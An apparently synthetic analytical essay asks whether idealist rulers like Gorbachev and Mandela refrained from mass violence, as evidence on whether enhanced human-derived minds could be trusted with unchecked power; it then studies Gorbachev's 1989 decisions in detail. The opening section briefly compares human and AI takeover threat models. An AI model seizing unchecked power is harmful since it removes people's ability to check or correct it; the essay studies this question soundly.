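# Idealist leaders with great power who refrained from mass violence

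## The question, and which leaders count

Some rulers have held great power and sincerely believed in a vision of a better society without killing large numbers of people to bring it about. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union, was one. Nelson Mandela of South Africa, George Washington of the United States and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania are other well-known examples, though each has a mixed record.

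Their conduct bears on an argument about the safety of future minds derived from human ones. Humans with unchecked power, meaning power that no court, rival, electorate or subordinate can effectively block, have often killed on a vast scale, and many of the killers sincerely thought they were improving the world. A mind derived from a human one would probably keep human motives, so it may be unsafe if made very powerful. Leaders who had unchecked power and a vision of a better world, but refrained from mass violence, are counterexamples to the historical pattern.

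Considerable evidence supports the historical premise. In *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues counted 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. They judged fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest, and attributed 69% of all deaths from mass violence in the period to fanatical actors. By fanaticism they mean dogmatic certainty combined with hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means. They acknowledge that some of their choices are debatable, such as splitting the Second World War into three entries, but are confident that fanatical actors would still account for most of the deaths if those choices were different. Maximilien Robespierre, who led the Terror during the French Revolution, is an early case. City Journal's *Why Robespierre Chose Terror*, a polemical essay, presents him as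 having set out to kill thousands of innocent people and says he "believed he was right to do it".

The 69% is the share of deaths that fanatics caused, not the share of sincere believers in power who went on to kill. Fanatics can cause most of the deaths even if few sincere believers in power go on to kill.

Extending conclusions about human rulers to human-derived minds requires assuming that the trouble lies in human biology and not only in the times those rulers lived in. Yudkowsky (2008) argued for a biological cause in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He proposed that evolution favoured people who honestly believed they should replace a corrupt leadership for the good of the tribe, but who exploited power once they had it. He concluded that humans run on "corrupted hardware" and should follow a rule against cheating to seize power even for the good of the tribe, since the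 feeling that one's own rule would help is itself suspect. An enhanced human would presumably still have this tendency, though he argued that a well-designed AI would not. This evolutionary argument provides no estimate of how strong the tendency is or how many people can resist it.

### Enhanced minds, and why people propose them

An enhanced mind is derived from a human mind but has abilities well beyond the normal human range. It might belong to a person who grew from an embryo selected or edited for high predicted intelligence, or to an adult with a brain implant. It might also have no body, as with an emulated brain, which is a computer simulation of a scanned human brain. Human intelligence amplification is any method of making living or future people much more intelligent.

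In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt online), who works on the subject, sets the goal of creating many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance. Benson-Tilsen expects the genetic route to work first and considers brain emulation the most dangerous, partly because an emulation could have distorted or alien values. No method is close to the goal yet, and children born through the genetic route would need decades to grow up.

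The case for trying comes from AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals are good for people and stay that way. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the problem is solvable in principle but beyond today's researchers, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only feels right. Alchemists trying to make gold had the same difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares think handing the work to an AI would not help, because an AI able to do it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting bad ideas to succeed. Frontier AI development would have to stop first, they say, and the enhanced researchers would then need years or decades.

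The idea has some funding, though not much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, planned to give $2–4 million in a 2026 round for human self-enhancement and empowerment, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026).

Much of the appeal rests on the claim that humans come "pre-aligned". Enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect no major problem in trusting them. But Yudkowsky had earlier called this same inheritance corrupted. The two positions are compatible only if something keeps the corruption in check. The safeguards listed in the supplement are choosing people who start out visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly, and having a well-designed institution with good incentives. The supplement also grants that worry about a power grab is "entirely reasonable". *Aligning Superintelligent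 Humans*, an otherwise hopeful essay about brain implants, similarly admits that typical people are bad at keeping their values when they gain power, and that picking kind candidates still requires trusting somebody.

Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides. *HIA and X-risk part 1* expresses the hope that widely available enhancement would strengthen the moral majority that keeps dangerous people in line, whereas a technology open only to a few could let them escape society's control. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) deliberately looks for ways the plan could go wrong, not all of which Benson-Tilsen believes. One is that very intelligent people would be so unusual that society couldn't instil its values in them or detect when they were lying. Another is that enhancement aimed at IQ would make people more capable without making them wiser, much as a three-year-old suddenly given an adult's strength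 would still have a child's self-control.

A harsher version of the worry does not depend on enhancement. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, leans toward the view in its title. Its main reason is that developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded humans for selfishness. It adds that whoever seizes control of the world is more likely than most people to be self-obsessed and manipulative. On balance, though, the note counts this kind of selection effect more heavily against AI, since an AI that seized power would be one whose training had at least partly failed. The note also acknowledges, against the view in its title, that many cruel people are cruel because it gets them something, and a ruler who already has everything would have less reason to mistreat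 anyone.

### Four tests for a counterexample

Mass violence is the deliberate killing by state agents of at least 1,000 noncombatants from a distinct group in one sustained period. Ebner and Whitehouse (2026) use this threshold in *Mapping threats from terrorists and tyrants*, part of their research at Oxford on the psychology of violent leaders. The threshold comes from earlier work by Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino. A leader shows restraint by not using mass violence despite having both the means and a reason to use it. An idealist leader is a ruler motivated mainly by a sincere vision for society rather than by personal wealth or position. Some studies call such rulers "policy-seeking".

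Together, these definitions give four tests, and many admired people fail at least one. The leader must have had the means to kill, faced a threat or temptation that made force attractive, held a sincere vision, and refrained from mass violence.

A leader had the means for mass violence only if soldiers or police would probably have obeyed an order to commit it. Althaus and colleagues cite Martin Luther King Jr. as a man of radical convictions who rejected violence. They are right about him, but he commanded no troops, so his example cannot show how conviction affects someone who has an army. A president can also lack the means. If the generals answer to nobody, or the old regime's officers still control the army, a president may have shed no blood only because no one would have carried out the order. Most heads of state who could order a massacre still lack unchecked power, because they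 have to fear a party, a court or a foreign lender afterwards. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a leader would act if nobody could punish them.

The leader must also have had some reason to kill. Ebner and Whitehouse use a model in which a person's identity fuses with that of a group, so that an attack on the group feels like an attack on the self. Fusion alone often leads to peaceful and generous behaviour, and it makes people willing to fight and die only when the group seems to be in danger. If that is right, a popular president of a calm and prosperous country has not been tested, and might have behaved quite differently in a civil war. Temptation can also provide a reason, since a victorious general with a loyal army and a weak legislature has something to gain by force even if no one is threatening him.

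Sincerity is the hardest to establish, because nearly every ruler professes ideals. What a leader said before gaining power is some help. Lenin, for example, was already calling for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. Sacrifices the leader made are probably better evidence. A ruler fails this test if the vision was a cover for staying in office or if there was no strong vision. A cautious administrator who kills nobody may never have had a cause that seemed worth killing for. Ebner and Whitehouse distinguish the Narcissist, who uses violence to protect his own position, from the Fanatic, who puts the group above personal gain and, they hypothesise, kills more people. The relevant comparison for the pessimistic argument is between their Fanatic and someone equally devoted who did not kill.

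The last test depends on who did the killing and how many died. A reader replying to *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* pointed out that Western powers encouraged the massacres in Indonesia in 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, and supported them with intelligence. A Western leader who backed the killers passes the test if it is read literally, because his own agents shot nobody, but few people would call that restraint. Under the threshold, a ruler also passes if his police killed 900 protesters or his policies starved villagers by mistake.

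### Not killing, tolerating opponents, leaving office

People who praise restrained leaders tend to treat these three things as one, but they don't always occur together. Lee Kuan Yew governed Singapore as prime minister for 31 years without mass killing, but his government detained opponents without trial. Augusto Pinochet, whose regime in Chile murdered thousands of people, gave up the presidency in 1990 after losing a referendum. Democracies tolerate opponents and replace their leaders regularly, but Althaus and colleagues still attribute just under 3% of the deaths since 1800 to them.

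Each kind of conduct relates to a different fear about enhanced minds. A mind that never kills might still silence everyone who disagrees with it. One that kills nobody and permits criticism might still hold power forever, which would leave later generations with no remedy if its values changed. A low death toll also doesn't prove that a government is good. Althaus and colleagues note that North Korea's death toll in recent decades is small compared with those of the worst atrocities, yet most of its 26 million people live in misery. The four tests above cover only killing, so a leader can pass them all and still have a poor record on allowing dissent and giving up power.

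### Four explanations

The least flattering explanation for why some leaders refrained is that circumstances made killing more harmful than useful to them, perhaps because they needed foreign loans or had a peaceful way out. The same leaders might have killed under different pressures.

Inclusive values may also explain the restraint. If an ideology counts opponents and minorities as members of the future society, killing them would defeat its purpose, whereas an ideology that excludes a group can make destroying that group look like progress.

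Character is separate from doctrine, since two people can share a doctrine and differ in how much they enjoy domination or crave revenge. If character decides the outcome, a crueller leader with Mandela's beliefs would have produced a different result.

Institutions may also prevent mass violence, through courts, parties, elections, term limits and officers who are free to refuse an order. The leader's intentions then matter less than what other people would allow.

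These accounts lead to different expectations about enhanced minds. If circumstance explains restraint, great ability could remove it, because a sufficiently capable mind could use force with little effort or risk. Inclusive values would help only if they survived enhancement. If character explains restraint, it may be important to choose the right people, and if institutions explain it, to make sure that somebody can still say no to them.

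Scholars disagree about how much each cause matters. Leader Maynard (2014), in *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, reports that ideology and armed conflict are the two factors that explanations of mass political violence stress most, but complains that theorists define ideology vaguely and may not mean the same thing by it. Ebner and Whitehouse see life experience and personality as deeper causes. One commenter on the essay by Althaus and colleagues blamed imbalances of power, citing the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism, and wanted power spread out whatever its holders believed. Someone defending the essay replied that the values of the powerful matter most, citing the relative peace of about 1990 to 2015, when the United States dominated the world. That example cannot settle the matter, because the United States had elections and courts as well as liberal values,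 and its institutions could explain the peace just as well.

### What a handful of cases can show

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that sincere believers with the means to kill always do so, and studying it closely may show how the restraint came about. But the pessimistic argument is only that such believers often kill, and a few leaders who refrained are compatible with that.

These cases cannot show how common restraint is, because they were chosen for it. Suppose four leaders pass all four tests. They would be half of the idealists who ever had the means and a reason to kill if there were eight, but only 2% if there were two hundred. Estimating the rate requires a list of leaders chosen without regard to outcome, including obscure cases in which mass violence was a real possibility but did not happen. Ebner and Whitehouse have made a start by comparing violent rulers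 with a control group who had the capability and opportunity for systematic violence but did not use it, though they did not choose that group for its idealism.

Even a high rate of restraint might not be enough. If twenty enhanced people each had unchecked power, and each independently had a 95% chance of refraining from mass violence, the chance that all twenty would refrain would be 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. The odds are much better if the others can stop one who does not refrain, but then none of the twenty has unchecked power.

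## Gorbachev in 1989

Mikhail Gorbachev became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985. The post made him leader of the Soviet Union and, in practice, of the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance with six communist states in Eastern Europe. Earlier Soviet leaders had sent troops to crush revolts in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989 communist rule broke down in all six allied states, but Gorbachev did not send troops into any of them.

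Gorbachev had the means to use force. About 380,000 Soviet soldiers were stationed in East Germany alone, and Kramer's *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* concludes that the Soviet army could still have held the bloc together if its political leaders had been willing to shed blood. Gorbachev also had a reason to use force, since he was losing the buffer that his country had won in the Second World War.

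Gorbachev's power had limits, because the Politburo, the party's top committee, could try to remove him. But the people most likely to try were hardliners who wanted to keep Eastern Europe. Fear of his rivals was therefore a reason to use force, so something else must have held him back.

### When he gave up intervention

Gorbachev later said that he told the allied leaders in March 1985 that Moscow would not interfere in their countries. He met them in Moscow when they came for the funeral of his predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko. Anatoly Chernyaev, later his foreign policy adviser, recalled him announcing that "kindergarten was over" and that each leader would answer to his own people, without interference from Moscow even if he asked for it. Savranskaya, in *The Logic of 1989*, a study of Soviet records and memoirs, accepts this account, although she did not have the transcript of the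 meeting. The Russian archives released the transcript in December 2010 after repeated requests from Kramer, who reports that it contradicts Gorbachev's recollection. Chernyaev did not become an adviser until 1986, so he was in no position to know what Gorbachev had said.

Other early records support Kramer. In 1986 Gorbachev told a Polish party congress that "socialist gains are irreversible", and he defended the Polish government's use of martial law in 1981 against Solidarity, the trade union movement that had become the main opposition. In Bratislava in April 1987 he said of the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia that "we came to the right conclusions then". This was close to the Brezhnev Doctrine, the policy that a threat to communist rule in one country concerned all communist countries and could justify invasion.

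The best written evidence for an early change comes from a Politburo meeting in July 1986. According to Savranskaya, Gorbachev said that the methods used in Hungary and Czechoslovakia were no good any more and "will not work", which sounds more like a judgement about effectiveness than a moral objection. Kramer cites notes of the same meeting as evidence that Gorbachev was not prepared to let communist rule collapse. Both readings could be right, since Gorbachev may have doubted that tanks would work and assumed that he would never have to choose between using them and losing an ally.

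Kramer dates the change to 1988. By then Gorbachev had replaced many opponents in the leadership, his first economic reforms had disappointed him, and a nuclear arms treaty had greatly improved relations with the United States. That June he told a party conference that imposing a social system on another country, especially by military means, belonged to the past.

In a speech to the United Nations in December 1988, Gorbachev rejected the use or threat of force in foreign policy and called freedom of choice a universal principle with no exceptions. He also announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops, 5,300 tanks and 24 tactical nuclear weapons from Eastern Europe within two years, without asking NATO for anything in return. The chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, resigned five days before the speech. Some Politburo members warned that the cuts would make the allied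 governments look undefended. Gorbachev accepted that risk, partly because he thought the country could not sustain any long-term economic policy without spending less on its army.

Kramer gives the most detailed account of the formal decision, which came in March 1989. He thinks Gorbachev feared a repeat of Hungary in 1956, when a violent uprising had forced Nikita Khrushchev to choose between invading and losing the country. Invading would ruin Gorbachev's reforms and his relations with the West, but if he did nothing, hardliners would probably try to depose him. In January an aide, Vadim Zagladin, proposed a review of all Soviet promises of military help. On 25 March the foreign minister, the defence minister and the head of the foreign trade commission reported that the treaties covered only attacks from outside, so an ally facing a revolt had no claim on Soviet troops.

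The Politburo and the Defence Council agreed that the Soviet Union would not intervene even if communist governments fell. Because they had shared in the decision, they could not easily use it against Gorbachev later. They kept the decision secret, even from allied leaders, for fear of demoralising them.

The date when Gorbachev renounced force helps explain why he did it. If he had renounced it on taking office, the natural explanation would be conviction. A decision in 1988 or 1989 is easier to explain by circumstances, since by then the bloc was costing the Soviet Union more and the West looked less threatening. But he may still have acted from conviction, if he had disliked the old policy for years before he was strong enough to change it.

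### From the Polish election to the Berlin Wall

Gorbachev's first serious test came in Poland. In partly free elections in June 1989, Solidarity won 99 of the 100 Senate seats and all 161 lower-house seats it could contest. The Polish interior ministry had prepared plans for martial law, but had to shelve them because Moscow accepted the result. In August the Polish communist leader, Mieczysław Rakowski, tried to delay a Solidarity-led government by demanding more ministries. Gorbachev advised him in a forty-minute phone call to avoid a confrontation, and Rakowski dropped the demand.

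Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted the Warsaw Pact to send troops to Poland to keep Solidarity out of government. The Soviet Politburo refused. In September Hungary opened its border with Austria, which let thousands of East Germans escape to the West. When the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, asked Gorbachev what he thought of this, Gorbachev replied that "the Hungarians are good people". Kramer thinks Gorbachev could have stopped the Hungarians without troops, by applying strong political pressure.

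East Germany mattered more to Moscow than any other ally. Gorbachev visited in October and hinted to the party leadership that it should replace Erich Honecker, the country's hardline leader. The Soviet troops there had orders to stay in their barracks. Honecker had hoped for Moscow's permission to crush the protests, and without it his government did not fire on the large demonstration in Leipzig on 9 October. The party replaced him ten days after Gorbachev's visit.

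The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November largely by accident. An East German official, Günter Schabowski, announced new travel rules on television without having studied them and wrongly said they took effect at once. Crowds gathered at the crossings, and border guards who could not reach their superiors let people through. Gorbachev was already in bed. The Soviet Politburo had spent that day discussing the economy and the possible secession of the Baltic republics, and it called no special session when the news arrived. Nobody in Moscow had to decide that night whether to defend the Wall. Gorbachev had made the decisions that mattered in the spring and had kept to them through the summer, when he could still have reversed them.

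### What force would have cost

Savranskaya argues that the peaceful outcome is no mystery. She found no record of anyone at a high level proposing to use force in Eastern Europe, and the memoirs of Gorbachev's hardline opponents don't mention such a proposal either. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later said that he and Gorbachev had come under pressure to repeat the interventions of 1956 and 1968, but Savranskaya thinks the pressure consisted mostly of warnings about "losing" the region. She argues that force would have been senseless and ineffective, and probably political suicide for Gorbachev. It would have destroyed perestroika, his programme of economic and political reform, along with the trust he had built abroad.

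In February 1989, researchers at the Bogomolov institute, which studied the socialist countries for the Soviet Academy of Sciences, advised the leadership that intervention in Eastern Europe would end perestroika and lose the world's trust, and would not save the allied governments anyway. Party officials wrote in a separate memorandum that the methods of 1956 and 1968 were very unlikely to be available, "both as a matter of principle and because of unacceptable consequences".

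Invading an Eastern European ally would also have endangered the Western credit and investment that Gorbachev needed. The Soviet Union supplied its allies with oil, gas and raw materials in exchange for manufactured goods that were often of poor quality. In March 1988 the prime minister, Nikolay Ryzhkov, told the Politburo that the world price of oil had fallen from 180 to 54 roubles a ton. Gorbachev put the cost of all foreign assistance at 41 billion roubles a year and said that Soviet people had to come first. By the end of 1989 only 11% of consumer goods were available without shortages.

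The bloc had also become less useful for defence. Long-range nuclear weapons had reduced the value of a buffer, and after his summits with Ronald Reagan, Gorbachev thought an attack from the West very unlikely. He therefore gave up less by letting Eastern Europe go in 1989 than Khrushchev would have in 1956.

Scholars disagree about how much the expense mattered. Lévesque (1997), in *The Enigma of 1989*, calls the idea that Moscow was dropping a burden largely mistaken. In his view, Gorbachev wanted to end the division of Europe gradually, with reformed communist parties still leading the eastern half, and refrained from force to protect this "grand design", which he expected to benefit the Soviet Union. Savranskaya, who has seen later evidence, gives the expense more weight, but she dates the real turnaround to the first half of 1988.

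The expense of the Eastern bloc can explain why Gorbachev had less to gain from keeping control of it, but not why he gave that control up, because his predecessors had paid for the bloc for decades and had given Poland extra subsidies during the crisis of 1980–81.

In interviews after he left office, Gorbachev gave a more dramatic reason, that using force to keep the Wall could have led to a third world war. This is hard to reconcile with the records from the time. The West had not fought for Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, and in the late 1980s the Soviet leadership thought a war in Europe extremely unlikely. His advisers instead feared the end of the reforms and of Western goodwill. The transcript of the March 1985 meeting is another reason not to rely heavily on his later recollections.

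### Aversion to bloodshed, and what counts as a cost

William Taubman's biography *Gorbachev: His Life and Times* (2017) gives more weight to Gorbachev's character and describes him as morally and emotionally averse to bloodshed. Savranskaya also lists this aversion among the causes, but only in one sentence. De Waal, a journalist who met Gorbachev three times, wrote *Three Cheers for the Man Who Did Nothing* (2011) as a birthday tribute. He says that Gorbachev did not want to see blood shed "by instinct, both personal and political".

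Gorbachev's reaction to the massacre in Beijing on 3–4 June 1989 fits this description. Three of his closest advisers told Kramer that Gorbachev, who had visited the city less than three weeks before, was shocked and nearly speechless. But they were loyal colleagues speaking a decade later. In public he was more cautious. When the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov began to denounce the killings in the Soviet parliament, Gorbachev turned off the microphone. He did tell the parliament in August that he deplored what had happened and that disputes should be settled by dialogue.

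A case in which force had few drawbacks would be a better test of Gorbachev's aversion to it, and Romania in December 1989 comes close. Ceaușescu's security forces were fighting a popular revolt, had fired on the Soviet embassy and had threatened to blow up nuclear power stations near the Soviet border. The United States and other Western governments said they would welcome Soviet intervention. Gorbachev still sent no troops, and according to Kramer he did not seriously raise the idea when the Politburo met. Fear of Western disapproval cannot explain that decision. But he had little to gain in Romania, and the Soviet army had left Afghanistan only ten months earlier after a long, unsuccessful war.

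Gorbachev's convictions and the losses he would have suffered by using force may not be competing explanations for his restraint, because his aims determined much of what he had to lose. Any Soviet leader would have had to pay for an occupation and might have lost Western loans. But only someone who wanted perestroika would have seen its end as a loss. Honecker, who detested the reforms, would have welcomed their end. Similarly, Gorbachev could lose the respect of Western leaders only because he had sought it. In *Dialogue*, the transcript of a 1998 conference of former Soviet and American officials and scholars, translated by Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, the historian Vladislav Zubok says that those leaders became Gorbachev's most important reference group, the people on whom he tried out his ideas.

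Kramer therefore thinks a different leader would have acted differently. Viktor Grishin, Grigorii Romanov and Nikolai Tikhonov were all senior hardliners in 1985, and Kramer finds it inconceivable that any of them would have refrained from force if they had needed it to keep the bloc. Savranskaya disagrees with him about when Gorbachev changed his mind, but she too can imagine force being used abroad if hardliners had staged a successful coup early enough. Nobody can test these claims directly, but they are plausible given what earlier Soviet leaders did. If they are right, circumstances alone did not determine the outcome.

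Gorbachev's vision also led him to underestimate the losses that restraint would bring. He and his advisers were sincere socialists who expected Eastern Europeans to choose a reformed socialism if free to do so, which is partly why he promised them freedom of choice. Zubok was struck by how often members of the inner circle had discussed the possible collapse of the bloc, and by how little Gorbachev did about their warnings. His conduct after June 1989 is more impressive than his speeches before it, because he kept his promise even when he could see communists losing elections.

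### Killings under his rule

Gorbachev's record is worse within the Soviet Union. In April 1989 soldiers broke up a pro-independence demonstration in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia, killing 19 people and wounding hundreds. Savranskaya attributes the order to Jumber Patiashvili, the Georgian party leader, and Kramer says that local officials acted without Gorbachev's authorisation and against his expressed wishes.

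Kramer writes that Gorbachev promptly condemned the operation, but Savranskaya says he failed to condemn it decisively, which led people to suspect him of complicity. He did permit an unprecedented parliamentary investigation. In May he told the Politburo that force was out of the question, "especially against our own people".

Eight months later he sent the army into Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan. A nationalist movement, the Azerbaijani Popular Front, controlled the streets, and local Communist officials were panicking. Mobs had also been attacking the city's Armenians, but most of the survivors had fled by the time the army moved in on the night of 19 January 1990. The soldiers killed more than 130 civilians. De Waal understands that Yevgeny Primakov, a senior official in Baku at the time, had advised against sending troops. This time there is no dispute that Gorbachev made the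 decision, and de Waal heard him say five years later that it was his deepest regret.

In January 1991 the violence reached the Baltic republics. Lithuania had declared independence the previous March, and on 10 January Gorbachev demanded that it restore the Soviet constitution. Three days later Soviet forces seized the television tower in Vilnius, and 14 civilians died. On 20 January special police attacked the interior ministry in Riga, the capital of Latvia, and five people died.

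Gorbachev denied ordering the assault in Vilnius. De Waal holds him more culpable for it than for Tbilisi, but says his security ministers were misleading him. Those ministers tried to overthrow him seven months later. In 2019 a Lithuanian court convicted the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, in his absence for his part in the attack.

The case against Gorbachev does not depend on a signed order. He had issued the ultimatum, he commanded the armed forces, and he had appointed the men who ran the operation. He also left them in their posts afterwards. If they misled him, he had good reason to dismiss them in January, and keeping them put other people at risk. In his defence, the attack in Vilnius stopped short of the Lithuanian parliament, which crowds were waiting to defend. He did not follow the attack with a wider campaign, and Lithuania kept its elected government.

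These four episodes killed about 170 people, well under the 1,000-death threshold for mass violence. De Waal calls Baku the cruellest act of Gorbachev's central government in six years, and contrasts the break-up of the Soviet Union with the far bloodier one in Yugoslavia. That judgement leaves out Afghanistan, where Soviet forces fought until February 1989, nearly four years into his rule. The war killed hundreds of thousands of civilians over the decade, many of them when Soviet aircraft bombed their villages.

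Gorbachev inherited the war in Afghanistan and made withdrawal one of his first priorities, but the war continued for years under his command. A strict count of civilian deaths could put him over the threshold for mass violence. The claim that he refrained from mass violence is safe only for Eastern Europe and the Soviet republics.

### Leaders who chose force

Other communist leaders faced mass protest at about the same time and responded with force. Chinese troops opened fire around Tiananmen Square on the night before the Polish election, and Kramer puts the number killed at more than a thousand. The Chinese Red Cross estimated 2,600, including some soldiers. Like Gorbachev, China's leaders had been reforming a communist economy and wanted Western trade and investment, but this did not stop them from using force.

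The two situations differed, however, because the crowds in Beijing threatened the Chinese party's own hold on power, while those in Warsaw and Leipzig threatened Gorbachev's allies. Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, warned his colleagues that they could end up under house arrest. Gorbachev might have been less patient with a million people outside the Kremlin, although when a reporter in Beijing asked him about such a situation, he said he would look for political methods.

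Comparing Chinese leaders with each other avoids this problem. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, wanted to compromise with the students, while Deng wanted to clear the streets. They faced the same crowd with the same army and economy, so national circumstances cannot explain why they disagreed. Their convictions or characters might. Their personal interests might too, since Zhao was identified with political reform and could have gained from it. Zhao lost the argument and was removed from his post. Nobody knows what he would have done if the decision had been his alone and the compromise had failed.

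In Romania, Ceaușescu's forces shot at protesters in December 1989. More than 1,000 people died in the revolution, most of them after Ceaușescu had fled the capital. He had fewer reasons than Gorbachev to hold back, because he had no reforms to protect and few friends abroad. He also had more to fear, and a firing squad shot him on Christmas Day. The two men and their positions differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate any one cause.

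Ceaușescu had championed national sovereignty since 1968, when he refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia. He gave up that principle in August 1989, when a non-communist government in Poland seemed to endanger his own rule. A leader can sincerely oppose intervention for twenty years and still abandon the principle the first time it becomes dangerous to him. Gorbachev kept his belief in freedom of choice even when he lost his allies, which was a harder test than any Ceaușescu had passed.

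The plotters of August 1991 make a closer comparison, because they lived in the same country and commanded the same army. A committee that included Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted to stop him from signing a treaty that would have given the republics much more power. They faced the same crisis as Gorbachev and had much the same information, but they chose force instead of negotiating as he did.

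But two of the plotters had gone along with his policy in Eastern Europe. Yazov, the defence minister, signed the March 1989 report on Soviet treaty obligations, and as late as 1990 he opposed using force beyond Soviet borders. Kryuchkov travelled to Warsaw in August 1989 to give Gorbachev's good wishes to Tadeusz Mazowiecki, the first non-communist prime minister in the bloc. Their later conduct suggests that a Soviet official could accept the peaceful loss of Eastern Europe without being strongly averse to violence. Gorbachev's acceptance of it is therefore weaker evidence about his character than it first appears.

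The coup is also poor evidence of what the plotters would have done if they had gained full control. It collapsed within three days, after three deaths, partly because some of the troops would not attack the Russian parliament. The plotters were willing to threaten violence, but it isn't clear that they were willing to commit a massacre.

### The same leader on both sides of the border

In 1989 and 1990 Gorbachev sent no troops against the revolutions abroad, but he sent the army into Baku, inside the Soviet Union. His personality can hardly have differed between the two cases, so an aversion to bloodshed cannot be the whole explanation for his restraint.

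The stakes were higher inside the Soviet Union, where losing Lithuania or Azerbaijan could lead to the end of the state, while losing Poland cost it an ally. When the Politburo discussed the Baltic republics on the day the Berlin Wall opened, Ryzhkov warned that Russia and Ukraine might produce secessionist movements too, saying "it smells of total collapse". Force was also easier to use at home. Sending soldiers to a Soviet city did not require an invasion, and local party leaders could ask for them or, as in Tbilisi, use them before Moscow had agreed.

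Gorbachev may also have applied different values inside the Soviet Union than in Eastern Europe. He had come to see Poles and Hungarians as nations with a right to choose, but he was slower to see Lithuanians that way. Savranskaya calls nationalism a blind spot for him and most of the Politburo, who had grown up with propaganda about harmony among the Soviet peoples. In December 1988 he asked Chernyaev whether the Baltic peoples really wanted to leave, and said they would perish if they cut themselves off. If he thought secession would ruin them, he might have seen stopping it as a way to protect them. Comparing Eastern Europe with the Soviet republics cannot separate this explanation from the higher stakes, because either would lead us to expect more force at home.

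Gorbachev's record rests on very few decisions. Other people gave the order in Tbilisi, and who authorised the attack in Vilnius is still disputed, so Baku is the only killing that he clearly set in motion. He let far more go without a fight, including in the end the Soviet Union, which dissolved in December 1991. By then, however, the failed coup had shifted most of his power to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, and the army might not have obeyed Gorbachev.

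Baku is still the most troubling case for anyone who would rely on a leader's character for restraint. In May 1989 Gorbachev had ruled out using force against his own people, and most witnesses believe he meant it. In January 1990 he still needed Western credit and had reforms to protect, but he sent troops into Baku anyway. A ruler who disliked bloodshed as much but needed no loans and had no reforms to lose would have had fewer reasons to hesitate.

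## Mandela and the inclusion of former enemies

Nelson Mandela, South Africa's president from 1994 to 1999, led the African National Congress (ANC) in the negotiations that ended apartheid, the country's system of white rule and racial segregation. Gorbachev was most restrained towards foreign countries and harsher with people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, whereas Mandela's enemies were compatriots with whom he had to go on sharing a country. They had kept him in prison for 27 years. His case is probably the best evidence that inclusive values can restrain a leader, because he stated those values in public thirty years before he took office.

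### The Freedom Charter and the speech from the dock

The doctrine goes back to the *Freedom Charter* (1955), which the ANC and its allies adopted at a mass meeting in Kliptown, near Johannesburg. The Charter opens by declaring that South Africa "belongs to all who live in it, black and white". It promises every national group equal status in the courts, the schools and the state, and calls for making it a crime to preach racial discrimination. It also calls for transferring the mines, banks and monopoly industries to public ownership and dividing the land among those who work it. White South Africans would therefore have a place in the new society, but some would lose a lot of property.

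Some ANC members objected to the idea that the country belonged to white people too. That was one reason a group of them left in 1959 to form the Pan Africanist Congress (PAC).

Mandela defended the inclusive view in April 1964, while on trial for sabotage. In his statement to the court, *I Am Prepared to Die* (Mandela, 1964), he said that he had fought against both white and black domination. He rejected the slogan of driving the white man into the sea, and said that he admired the British Parliament and the independence of American judges.

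Mandela had not always been so open to allies from outside his own movement. In the 1940s he belonged to a group that tried to expel communists from the ANC, because he feared they would dilute African nationalism. His side lost the vote heavily, and he later came to believe that the ANC should be a kind of parliament for people of many convictions. This suggests that he learned at least some of his inclusiveness as an adult.

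### Why he took up sabotage

Mandela was not a pacifist. In 1961 he helped found Umkhonto we Sizwe ("Spear of the Nation", or MK), the ANC's armed wing. At his trial he gave two reasons. He thought violence had become inevitable, and that without responsible leaders it would turn into terrorism and leave more bitterness between the races than a war would. He also argued that the government had closed every lawful way of opposing white supremacy. Police had killed 69 unarmed people at Sharpeville in March 1960, and the government had then banned the ANC. When Mandela organised a peaceful national strike in 1961, the government sent soldiers and armoured vehicles into the segregated townships where black people had to live.

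MK's founders considered sabotage, guerrilla warfare, terrorism and open revolution, and decided to exhaust sabotage before trying anything else. They hoped that attacks on power plants, railways and telephone lines would scare away foreign capital until white voters reconsidered their position. Members had strict orders not to injure or kill anyone, and were not allowed to carry weapons on operations. The first attacks, on 16 December 1961, targeted government buildings in three cities.

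Mandela told the court that sabotage offered "the best hope for future race relations". This reason for restraint assumes that the two races will share a future, so here the doctrine directly shaped his choice of tactics. But he also gave the purely practical reason that a rebellion would let the government slaughter Africans indiscriminately. Meanwhile he prepared for a wider war, touring Africa in 1962 to arrange military training for recruits and taking a course himself.

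The speech is imperfect evidence of what Mandela believed, because sabotage carried the death penalty and he had every reason to sound moderate in court. His later conduct is a better guide. In 1985 President P. W. Botha offered to free him if he renounced violence, and Mandela refused. The refusal shows that he was devoted to the cause and had not given up force in principle, but it reveals little about how he would treat white people if he won.

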